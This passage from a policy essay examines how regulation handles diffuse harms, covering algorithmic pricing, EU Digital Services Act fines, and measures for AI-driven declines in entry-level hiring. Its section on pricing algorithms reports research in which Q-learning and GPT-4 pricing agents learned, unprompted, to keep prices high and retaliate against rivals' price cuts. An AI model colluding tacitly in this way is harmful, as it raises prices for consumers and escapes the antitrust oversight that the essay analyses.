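American law gives a strong reason to treat foreign and domestic influence differently. Foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to spend money on American elections, and Congress has banned them from doing so, whereas the First Amendment protects Americans who publish misleading political opinions. Free speech protections therefore explain why prosecutors charged Russians and not domestic commentators. They are a weaker explanation for why Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act, a 2017 bill that would have made large platforms keep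 public records of who paid for political advertisements. Broadcasters already had to keep such records, and the bill's sponsors used fresh evidence of Russian advertising to argue for a rule that would have covered everyone.

The measured effects of both kinds of influence are small, so weak evidence cannot explain why foreign accounts received so much more attention. But the best studies appeared years after the charges and hearings, and a government may reasonably punish an attempt to interfere in an election even if it fails. The comparison is therefore better evidence that culprit bias shapes public attention than that it shapes law.

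### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. If the managers of two petrol stations agree to charge $4 a gallon, they can go to prison. If each manager instead watches the other's sign and stays at $4 for fear of starting a price war, drivers pay the same and nobody has broken the law. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they long thought it was difficult to sustain without communication, especially among more than a few sellers.

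Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, investigated whether software could learn it alone. They created a simulated market in which two firms sold similar products and repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. The algorithm kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had used:

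new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight on new experience and δ is how much the firm values future profit. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the profit is 6, the best estimate for the next round is 105, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 105), or about 100.9. The formula has no term for the other firm's interests, and the algorithms could communicate only through prices.

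The researchers measured the outcome as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the firms would earn $100 under competition and $150 as a perfect cartel, a gain of 80% means they earn $140. In the simulations, the gain was typically between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, which still left profits well above the competitive level.

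High prices alone might have meant that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few rounds. The retaliation usually made the original cut unprofitable. The algorithms had learned to deter price cuts by retaliating, which is how cartels keep prices high, although no person had programmed or agreed to this.

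The learning was slow, often taking hundreds of thousands of rounds. A firm that changed its prices every hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Firms could train their software in simulations first, but real rivals may use different algorithms, and costs and demand change. Later research has made the result harder to dismiss. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave pricing decisions to agents built on GPT-4 and asked them to pursue long-run profit. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

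There is also evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the software needed time to learn. The stations did not disclose when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the dates from sudden changes in how each station set prices.

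### RealPage and the new state laws

RealPage, a Texas software company, recommends rents to landlords who manage millions of American flats. In August 2024, the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their leases and that its software used the data to keep rents high. That December, White House economists estimated that such software cost tenants in affected buildings about $70 a month on average. As with the hiring change, each person loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but the estimated total for 2023 was $3.8 billion.

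The lawsuit was possible because the landlords shared a supplier and exchanged information through it. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and let it train its models on that data only after it was at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Landlords could still use software that relied on their own records and advertised rents.

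Courts have been less receptive when no one shared data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued under Section 1 because competing hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because each hotel had licensed the software independently, the software did not pool their confidential information, and the hotels remained free to ignore its recommendations. The guests therefore had no remedy under Section 1, even if the software raised prices.

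Two states have since changed their laws. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing a business to adopt the software's prices. It also helps lawsuits survive a motion to dismiss. New York's law goes further, but only for rented homes. It treats landlords as party to an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly follow recommendations from software that combines data from several landlords. A tenant's lawyer does not have to show that the landlords ever dealt with one another.

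| | Federal law | California | New York (rented homes only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitors agree to follow the same software** | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal if the software combines their data |
| **Competitors separately adopt software that pools their data** | Depends on evidence of an agreement | Depends on evidence of an agreement or coercion | Illegal if they act knowingly or recklessly |
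| **Each competitor's own algorithm learns to keep prices high** | Legal | Legal | Legal |

Calvano's algorithms belong in the bottom row. New York no longer requires proof of an ordinary agreement, but its law still requires a common supplier, who serves as the culprit. RealPage has challenged even this limited extension as a restriction on its speech.

The difficulty of writing a workable rule explains the gap in the law better than blame does. In 1962, the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that courts could not sensibly order companies to ignore how their rivals would respond to a price change, because no rational seller can do so. This objection is serious and much older than pricing software, though software weakens it somewhat. Nobody can inspect a manager's thoughts, but the economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that investigators test an algorithm by feeding it different prices,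 and that legislators ban designs that punish a rival's price cuts. The evidence from real markets is weak, so they have had little reason to try so far. Lobbying probably contributes to the gap too, but national security does not.

### Duties without proof of wrongdoing

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 instead requires the largest platforms and search engines to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks" that stem from the design or use of their services. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these rules, the Act's strictest, apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Under the Act, the term "systemic risks" includes the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

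A platform must therefore study a harm even if the harm comes entirely from lawful posts. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can penalise a company for a poor assessment or for doing too little about a risk, without proving that a particular video made a particular teenager ill. The Commission also proposed the act without waiting for a scandal. It did so in December 2020, ten months before Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told Congress about internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers.

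Haugen's leak comes close to separating the effect of blame from that of lobbying, because it changed the story while the companies' interests stayed the same. In the United States, it led to hearings and a children's safety bill that the Senate passed 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. House members were still negotiating in June 2026, when they announced a deal that added privacy and data-broker provisions to their own version (Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026)). A well-documented culprit and sympathetic victims were not enough to get the bill through the House, which supports the lobbying explanation, although legislators also disagreed about free speech and state laws.

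Shortly before the first fine, the DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) argued that enforcement in Europe was slow partly because the law is complex and partly because of geopolitics. The Commission had imposed three fines by July 2026, and Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026) compares them. The table adds two later cases that the Commission has not yet decided.

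| Company | Action | Subject | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | Specific rules |
| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Illegal and unsafe products | Systemic risk |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | Systemic risk |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | Repeated videos about sadness and body image | Systemic risk |
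| Meta | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | Systemic risk |

Regulators fined X for breaching specific rules, such as the ban on deceptive design, and could establish the breaches without measuring any harm to society. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, with the American government's support (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Meta avoided a decision on other specific rules by promising to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

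Fines for breaching the systemic-risk duties make up €750 million of the €870 million total, or 86%. Both of these fines concern illegal goods, for which individual sellers are to blame, so they are weaker evidence that regulators can act on diffuse harm than their size suggests. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that an independent organisation bought and tested products from Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and had not properly considered whether its recommendations and paid influencers spread illegal products.

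The AliExpress case was similar. Investigators found that dangerous goods stayed on sale after someone had flagged them, and that the company had overstated how well its detection systems worked. When announcing the penalty, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that "scale is not an excuse" (European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026)). That principle could help address diffuse harm, which companies often describe as an unavoidable result of serving millions of people. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate.

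Meta's case also involves deliberate offenders. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess how scammers used its advertisements, including fake AI-generated endorsements by public figures. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements had produced billions of views in the EU. While the police would look for the fraud rings, the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and share warnings with banks, which is broadly in line with Calabresi's principle.

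TikTok's case is closest to a diffuse harm. Its "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user watches, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, even if no single video is illegal or decisive. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the case EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and said it addressed "a business model". TikTok can still contest the finding. A campaign group's article, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), says earlier preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram concern features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay.

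The focus on unsafe goods could have several explanations. The simplest is that their harm is easier to prove. A laboratory can test a charger in a day, whereas researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. Removing a dangerous toy also raises fewer free speech concerns than changing which opinions people see. Diplomacy may have played a part too, since both systemic-risk fines were against Chinese companies, while the American government has intervened against the fine on X. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the pending cases against Meta will be a better test.

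Elections suggest that a foreign culprit can still shape what regulators focus on, even when the law does not require one. The duty to protect civic discourse also covers domestic manipulation, but when the Commission opened a case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe must protect its democracies from "any kind of foreign interference" (European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews the law's performance in the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 and calls the results sobering.

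The system also depends on what companies choose to examine. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. One of X's reports had rated the spread of such material a low risk. The Commission is still investigating. If a company can omit a harm this serious and plainly illegal, it could more easily omit one that builds up slowly.

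Compliance after a fine is uncertain too. A board of national regulators reviews each company's plan to correct a breach, but the Commission makes the final decision. It accepted X's plan, with further clarifications, after the board warned that some measures were insufficient. It backed Temu's plan in October 2026 (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)). But it has also preliminarily found that Temu did too little to reduce the risk of illegal sales (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

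Like the AI Act, the Digital Services Act applies its duties to each company separately. If a teenager spends 40 minutes a day on each of five apps, each company assesses only its own 40 minutes. The board partly addresses this by publishing an annual report on risks that recur across platforms. Its second report, in July 2026, found that outsiders consistently identified risks that companies' assessments had missed.

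In August 2026, the Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT by classifying it as a very large search engine. OpenAI must therefore assess how the service affects elections, children and mental health in the EU, even if nobody has misused it. The act's list of systemic risks does not include employment or wages, so OpenAI would have no clear duty to examine the hiring change.

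## How AI oversight could reach harms without a culprit

None of the AI laws and bills described so far would make anyone respond to the hiring change. Five other remedies might, because they do not depend on proving who caused a harm.

| Remedy | What triggers it | Who must act | Who pays | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring conditions | A date in the calendar | Employers and statistics agencies | Employers and taxpayers | Partly in force in some American states |
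| Thresholds agreed in advance | A statistic passes a set level | A named agency | Taxpayers | In force for unemployment benefits, not for AI |
| A body for system-wide AI risk | Its own study of many firms together | The body, then the firms | Taxpayers, or firms through a fee | Exists in finance, only a proposal for AI |
| Levies and no-fault funds | Sales of a product, then a claim | Companies and the fund | Companies and their customers | In force for vaccines, a bill for AI |
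| Comparing risks with budgets | A date in the calendar | Agencies and auditors | Taxpayers | Tried once for the environment, only a proposal for AI |

To compare the remedies, suppose 2,000 accountancy firms normally hire 20 beginners each a year, or 40,000 altogether. In the year they adopt AI tools, they hire only 16 each, which is 8,000 fewer beginners, a fall of 20%. Hiring of beginners also falls by 8% in similar occupations that use little AI. If accountancy hiring would have fallen by the same 8% without AI, the firms would have hired 36,800 beginners, so AI accounts for 4,800 of the 8,000 lost jobs. But AI's share could be close to zero if high interest rates hit accountancy unusually hard, or close to all 8,000 if AI also reduced hiring in the other occupations.

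### Evidence on AI and entry-level work

Researchers also disagree about how much of the change in real labour markets AI has caused. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises several studies. One found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms. Another, by Chandar, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI employed fewer junior staff relative to senior staff, mainly because they hired juniors more slowly.

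Some of the apparent effect may come from a general slowdown in hiring. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 each year. If it stops hiring for a year, for whatever reason, its youngest group shrinks by a quarter and its older group grows, even though it has dismissed nobody. Unemployment in highly exposed occupations had also started to rise before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that something else was already raising it.

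*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same household survey as Chandar, with data through September 2026. It takes the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs, subtracts the change in other jobs, and then subtracts the same difference for older workers. Suppose young workers' employment is flat in exposed jobs and grows by 6% in others, while older workers' employment grows by 8% in exposed jobs and 2% in others. The result is (0 − 6) − (8 − 2) = −12 points, even though no group shrank. The actual national result was about −12 points, and the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed.

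Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have therefore probably done worse than other workers, but nobody knows how much of the difference is due to AI. A government that waits for an agreed figure before acting may wait for years.

### Measuring conditions instead of incidents

Several American states try to find AI's share of layoffs by asking employers, who seem to give different answers to different audiences. American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas cited in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none blamed AI, the National Law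 Review reports. AI may have played no part in those layoffs, but companies may also be more willing to mention it to investors, who might welcome the efficiency, than to a labour department that might ask questions.

Most of the measures so far would miss the accountancy firms.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it record the 8,000 missing jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox on layoff notices | In force | No, because the firms dismissed nobody |
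| Connecticut's rules on AI in layoff notices | In force since October | No, for the same reason |
| California's tracker of unemployment claims | In force since June | Very few, because most beginners cannot claim |
| California's SB 951, on layoffs due to automation | Law, but takes effect in July 2027 | No, except perhaps in a later report on hiring |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June, still unsigned in early September | Some |
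| The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill | Some |

California's tracker combines unemployment insurance claims with estimates of how much of each job AI could do. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026) reports that the first data showed no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations. But claims rose among exposed workers with college degrees. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which updates the figures monthly, showed a modest fall in such claims in October.

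The researchers behind the tracker describe its results as an early signal (Route Fifty, *California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026). The tracker cannot prove that AI caused any layoff, and it misses gig workers, the self-employed and people who never file a claim (The Next Web, 2026). A graduate who never got a first job usually has no claim to file. An occupation could therefore stop hiring beginners altogether without producing many claims, so the tracker's failure to find large differences by age is weak evidence against the studies of young workers.

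SB 951 shows how a law can lose its coverage of diffuse harm before it is enacted. California employers must already give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. From July 2027, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, they must also list the tasks it will take over. Earlier versions would have required a separate notice when an employer stopped hiring because of AI, but legislators removed this requirement, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). A California State Assembly committee described the requirement as covering employers that permanently stop hiring for a particular position, so even that would have missed the accountancy firms, which still hire 16 beginners a year.

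The enacted law requires the state's employment department to report on AI's effects on hiring by January 2028. It does not change how large a layoff must be to require notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)).

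New York's bill comes closer. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require every publicly traded company, and every other business with more than 50 employees, to estimate each year how many workers it had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many previously filled positions it had decided not to fill. A business that failed to report could pay up to $500 a day, though it would first have 90 days to correct the problem. Both houses passed the bill in June (The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)), and legislators were still urging Governor Hochul to act on it in September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026)).

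Under the bill's wording, the accountancy firms' reports could add up to anything from zero to 8,000. A position counts if AI was even part of the reason for leaving it empty. If every firm left four old posts vacant and thought AI had a little to do with it, the total would be 8,000, but it would be zero if they all blamed the economy. A growing firm that decided against creating four new posts because of AI would report nothing, since nobody had ever filled them.

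In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining every quarter (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators unveil bill requiring AI layoff reporting*). Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced it in November 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Warner's Workforce Transparency Act would set up a voluntary scheme instead (American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* expresses doubt that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

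Governments could avoid much of the problem by asking firms for facts instead of reasons. A firm knows how many beginners it hired, what it paid them and which AI tools it bought, and tax offices already hold much of the payroll data. Statisticians could then compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later. This would be less work for employers than guessing at their own motives every year, and false payroll figures are easier to detect than false explanations. Job counts would still miss changes in the work itself. The experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) expect AI to change what people do at work more than it causes mass unemployment.

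Companies may also change whatever the government counts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that firms learn to satisfy regulatory categories without reducing the harm, or move the harm to places with less monitoring. For example, an accountancy firm could call its beginners "associates", or send junior work to a contractor abroad. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate how often this happens. A statistics agency can make such evasion harder by classifying workers by age and experience instead of job title, and by checking payroll data against job advertisements. Firms also have less reason to disguise the data if the data can't lead to a penalty.

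### Thresholds that oblige an agency to act

Measuring a harm does not oblige anyone to act on it. American states have documented farm runoff for decades without triggering a duty to clean it up, but when a city breaches an air-quality standard, the law requires a cleanup. A legal threshold for the decline in entry-level work would create a similar duty. Legislators would decide in advance how large a decline would trigger it, which agency would have to respond and where the money would come from.

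Since 1970, US states have paid unemployment benefits for extra weeks when their unemployment rates pass certain levels, whatever the cause. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would extend benefits from up to 26 weeks to 52 when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It would also cover more kinds of workers. Wyden presents the bill as preparation for job losses from AI, but nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible.

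A national unemployment threshold would not detect the drop in hiring at the accountancy firms. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so even if all 8,000 missing beginners were unemployed, the national rate would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. A threshold for each occupation could detect the drop. For example, if hiring of beginners in an occupation fell at least 15% below its three-year average, the labour department would have 60 days to publish an investigation and either act or explain why not.

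The choice of statistic matters more than it may seem. The table applies five thresholds, four of them invented, to the recent American evidence.

| Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| National unemployment reaches 8.5% | No action |
| Claims from exposed occupations rise by 25% across California | No action |
| The same claims rise by 25% in the San Francisco Bay Area | Action |
| The number of young people in exposed jobs falls by 10% nationally | No action |
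| Young people's employment in exposed jobs falls by 10% relative to other jobs and older workers | Action |

Under the Bay Area figure, officials would have had to respond without knowing whether AI was responsible, because technology companies there had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut staff as interest rates rose. The last two thresholds give opposite answers from the same household survey, so legislators would have to decide whether they were worried about young people losing ground or only about their numbers falling.

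Thresholds can also give false alarms. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households automatically when average unemployment over three months rose half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. The rule would have identified every American recession since 1970. In July 2024 unemployment passed the threshold, but no recession followed. Monitoring more statistics produces more false alarms. If an agency monitors 400 occupations and each has a 5% chance of a misleading drop in any year, it should expect 20 false alarms a year. If it acts only when two independent sources, each with that 5% chance, both show a drop, the expected number falls to one. Sources such as payroll records and job advertisements are not fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

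False alarms are easier to tolerate if the first response is small. Crossing the threshold might start only an investigation, and a larger or longer fall would release money. Even if high interest rates rather than AI caused the fall in accountancy hiring, the beginners still need work, so help for them is not wasted. The cause matters more when officials choose the kind of help. A temporary hiring subsidy suits a recession, while a permanent change in the work calls for training in something else.

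The design of a subsidy can change its cost considerably. Suppose the government pays $5,000 for every beginner hired, and 2,000 firms each hire 17 instead of 16. The government pays $170 million for 34,000 beginners to gain 2,000 jobs, or $85,000 per extra job. If it pays only for each firm's hires beyond the first 15, and firms respond in the same way, it pays $20 million for 4,000 beginners, or $10,000 per extra job.

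Firms and officials may try to influence a statistic that determines subsidy payments. Firms near the threshold could delay hiring to obtain the subsidy, and a minister could press for a definition that kept the official fall just below the threshold, at 14.9%. Both would have less to gain if support grew gradually with the size of the fall instead of starting at a single cut-off. The most likely failure is that a legislature that dislikes the cost suspends the threshold when payment is due, though it would at least have to do so openly.

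### A body responsible for system-wide AI risk

A threshold works only for a harm that somebody expected. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores harms that arise when many AI agents interact and that are hard to predict from any single agent. In one scenario, agents trading electricity on a power grid may make prices unstable by all reacting to a signal in the same way, or may learn to keep prices high without any agreement. The scenarios show how such harms could happen but don't establish how likely they are.

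AI policy has no close equivalent of the committees that oversee the whole financial system. Government testing centres generally examine models one at a time. Developers that sign the EU's code must report on four named risks. Job losses are not among them, so the AI Office could compare reports on employment only if developers chose to cover it. A draft bill in the US House would increase federal monitoring of AI's effects on the labour market, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, but monitoring would not give anyone power over many firms at once.

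Such a body would need the power to demand comparable data from developers and their customers. Suppose half of the 2,000 accountancy firms adopted AI in January and the other half in July. If hiring of beginners falls in each group only after it adopts AI, AI is probably responsible. If hiring falls in both groups in January, something else is a better explanation, although some firms may stop hiring beginners because they expect to buy AI later. No single developer could make this comparison unless it supplied nearly all the firms.

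What the body should do next is less clear. It could require every large accountancy firm to train a minimum number of beginners in proportion to its staff, so that no firm could leave the cost of training to its rivals. It could not sensibly order each firm to keep hiring people it does not need. The training rule would be worthwhile only if the profession still needed experienced accountants in ten years, which AI makes uncertain.

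Financial regulation suggests that the body's value would depend on its powers. For most rules on activities, America's stability council can only make recommendations, while Britain's committee can give some binding instructions. Binding powers increase the risk of overreach, because almost anything can affect "the system". Legislators could limit that risk by tying each power to a measured condition and making every order expire after a year unless they renewed it. Paz likewise wants regulators to treat rules as experiments, simulating their effects beforehand and revising them afterwards. But simulations of a labour market could easily be wrong, and firms find it hard to plan around rules that keep changing.

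The body could also come under the influence of the companies it oversees, since it would depend on a few developers for data and expertise. Publishing the data would let outsiders check its conclusions, and funding it through a fixed fee or general taxation would make its budget less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Neither would solve the problem completely. Limiting the body to investigating and publishing would give companies less reason to capture it, but would also make it much easier to ignore.

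### Levies and no-fault funds

America's vaccine injury programme is a useful model for compensating people regardless of fault. In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine, and several makers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that pays people who may have been injured by a vaccine. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, so a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

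A vaccine-injury claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the injury is listed in an official table and began within a set time after vaccination (four hours for a severe allergic reaction), the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Other claimants must prove that the vaccine caused their injury. The compensation programme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government never concluded that a vaccine caused the injury.

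This would be hard to copy for entry-level jobs, because unemployment has no equivalent of a reaction within four hours. Suppose 50,000 graduates normally compete for the 40,000 accountancy posts, so 10,000 miss out, and that number rises to 18,000 when hiring falls. On the earlier guess that AI eliminated 4,800 posts, it accounts for only about 27% of the 18,000. Nobody can tell which graduates those are, so a fund that required proof would pay almost nobody. A $5,000 grant to all 18,000 would cost $90 million, and most of it would go to people whom AI had not affected.

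In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance supported workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, but only after the Labor Department investigated whether trade was an important cause. Congress let the program's authority to accept new applications lapse in July 2022. A training fund open to all beginners would avoid these investigations, and a levy would serve only to pay for it.

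Senator Mark Kelly's 2026 bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, would create an AI Horizon Fund. In his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters say the AI industry would pay for job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. In California, a May 2026 executive order asks officials to explore voluntary or mandatory ways to direct AI companies' revenue towards the public good, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*. Neither has yet imposed a levy.

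If AI developers sold $3 billion of services to the country's employers, a 3% levy would raise the $90 million. The developers would probably pass some of it on to customers, including firms that use AI to train beginners. An employer that ran a free, downloadable model on its own computers might pay nothing. A flat levy also gives developers no reason to design tools that preserve junior work, just as the vaccine tax does not reward a safer vaccine. A levy that varied with the effect on jobs would fix this, but officials would have to measure that effect, which is again the problem of attribution.

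Governments can charge employers instead. Since 2017, large British employers have paid a levy of 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million towards apprenticeships, whether or not they have cut junior posts. They can spend the money on approved training, and many used it to train existing staff. Fewer people started apprenticeships than before the levy. A fund for beginners would therefore need to define who qualifies.

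No-fault funds can also protect real wrongdoers, a risk that the other remedies mostly avoid. In return for the vaccine tax, Congress restricted lawsuits against manufacturers, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that claimants cannot sue over a vaccine's design. AI companies might ask for similar protection in return for a levy. If they got it, a developer that knowingly released a dangerous product would pay the same as a careful one. This risk comes from the immunity, so legislators could create the fund without it and let the fund sue a company if evidence of wrongdoing emerged later.

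When the budget is fixed, studying diffuse harms takes officials away from pursuing criminals. But good measurement can also help investigators. For example, payroll records may show that a few firms account for most of the missing jobs.

### Comparing risks with budgets

None of these remedies ensures that a government divides its effort sensibly among risks. To check whether it does, an agency could publish estimates every year or two of how much harm each AI risk causes, how much of that harm another million dollars would prevent, and how much money and staff the risk already receives. The EPA's experts produced the first part of such a comparison in 1987. Since 2008, Britain has published a register that rates the likelihood and impact of national risks but does not compare them with departments' spending. For AI, the expert ratings and document counts described earlier supply some of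 this information, but they leave out budgets, staff and costs.

In the accountancy example, suppose each of the 8,000 missing beginners takes a job that pays $5,000 less in the first year. The total loss is $40 million, compared with $100 million for the voice fraud. An agency might assign 50 people to the fraud and nobody to the fall in hiring. If it divided staff in proportion to harm, it would assign two people to the fall in hiring for every five on the fraud.

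Proportional staffing would be a mistake if one problem were easier to reduce than the other. At $10,000 per extra job, another $1 million of the narrower hiring subsidy creates 100 jobs. If each job is worth an extra $5,000 a year to the beginner, the subsidy prevents $500,000 of loss after one year, or $2.5 million if the advantage lasts five years. If $1 million of extra policing would prevent $4 million of fraud, the agency should spend its next million on the police. The police will take the easiest fraud cases first, so the agency should reconsider as the returns fall.

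A comparison like this could therefore support the current priorities or challenge them. It is also the most direct test of culprit bias among the five remedies. If the agency kept spending on fraud once another million would prevent more harm in hiring, severity and tractability would no longer explain its choice.

The figures would be uncertain, and an agency rating its own work would be tempted to conclude that it had been right. Opponents of regulation could pick the numbers that suited them, as they did with the EPA's rankings. An independent auditor could prepare the comparison, publish ranges instead of single figures and require agencies to explain the largest gaps. Even then, the exercise might become the kind of ritual that Paz calls compliance without control. A legislature could reduce that risk by holding hearings on the comparison before setting budgets.

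### What each of the three views could accept

People who believe that blame influences what gets regulated have the most reason to want thresholds and budget comparisons, because both make officials consider a harm before the public is angry about it. These people should be more cautious about levies. A levy on unpopular technology companies could satisfy the demand for a culprit even if the money it raised bore little relation to what beginners needed.

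Defenders of regulation that focuses on responsible parties could accept measurement, since uncertainty about a harm is a good reason to study it. They could also accept thresholds that trigger public spending, because these impose no special burden on a lawful business. They would resist a body that could restrict thousands of firms without evidence of fault, but might accept limits when members of a group could cheaply prevent a harm together but not alone. They could accept budget comparisons if tractability counted as well as severity.

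Critics who think governance names too few culprits would want measurement to provide data on individual employers and developers, at least for investigators, as well as totals. They would also want a system-wide body that could demand internal documents. They could accept a levy if it rose with a company's contribution to the harm. A no-fault fund would trouble them, especially one with immunity, because companies could pay a small charge and never explain their decisions. Thresholds have a similar weakness, since an agency can help the beginners without asking who decided to stop hiring them.

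All three groups could support matching payroll records with data on AI purchases, although they would disagree about who should see the results. The cost need not be large. California's employment department expected an earlier version of SB 951, which covered hiring as well as layoffs, to cost it a one-time $1.8 million plus at least $400,000 a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). That estimate excluded employers' costs and the work of matching the records.
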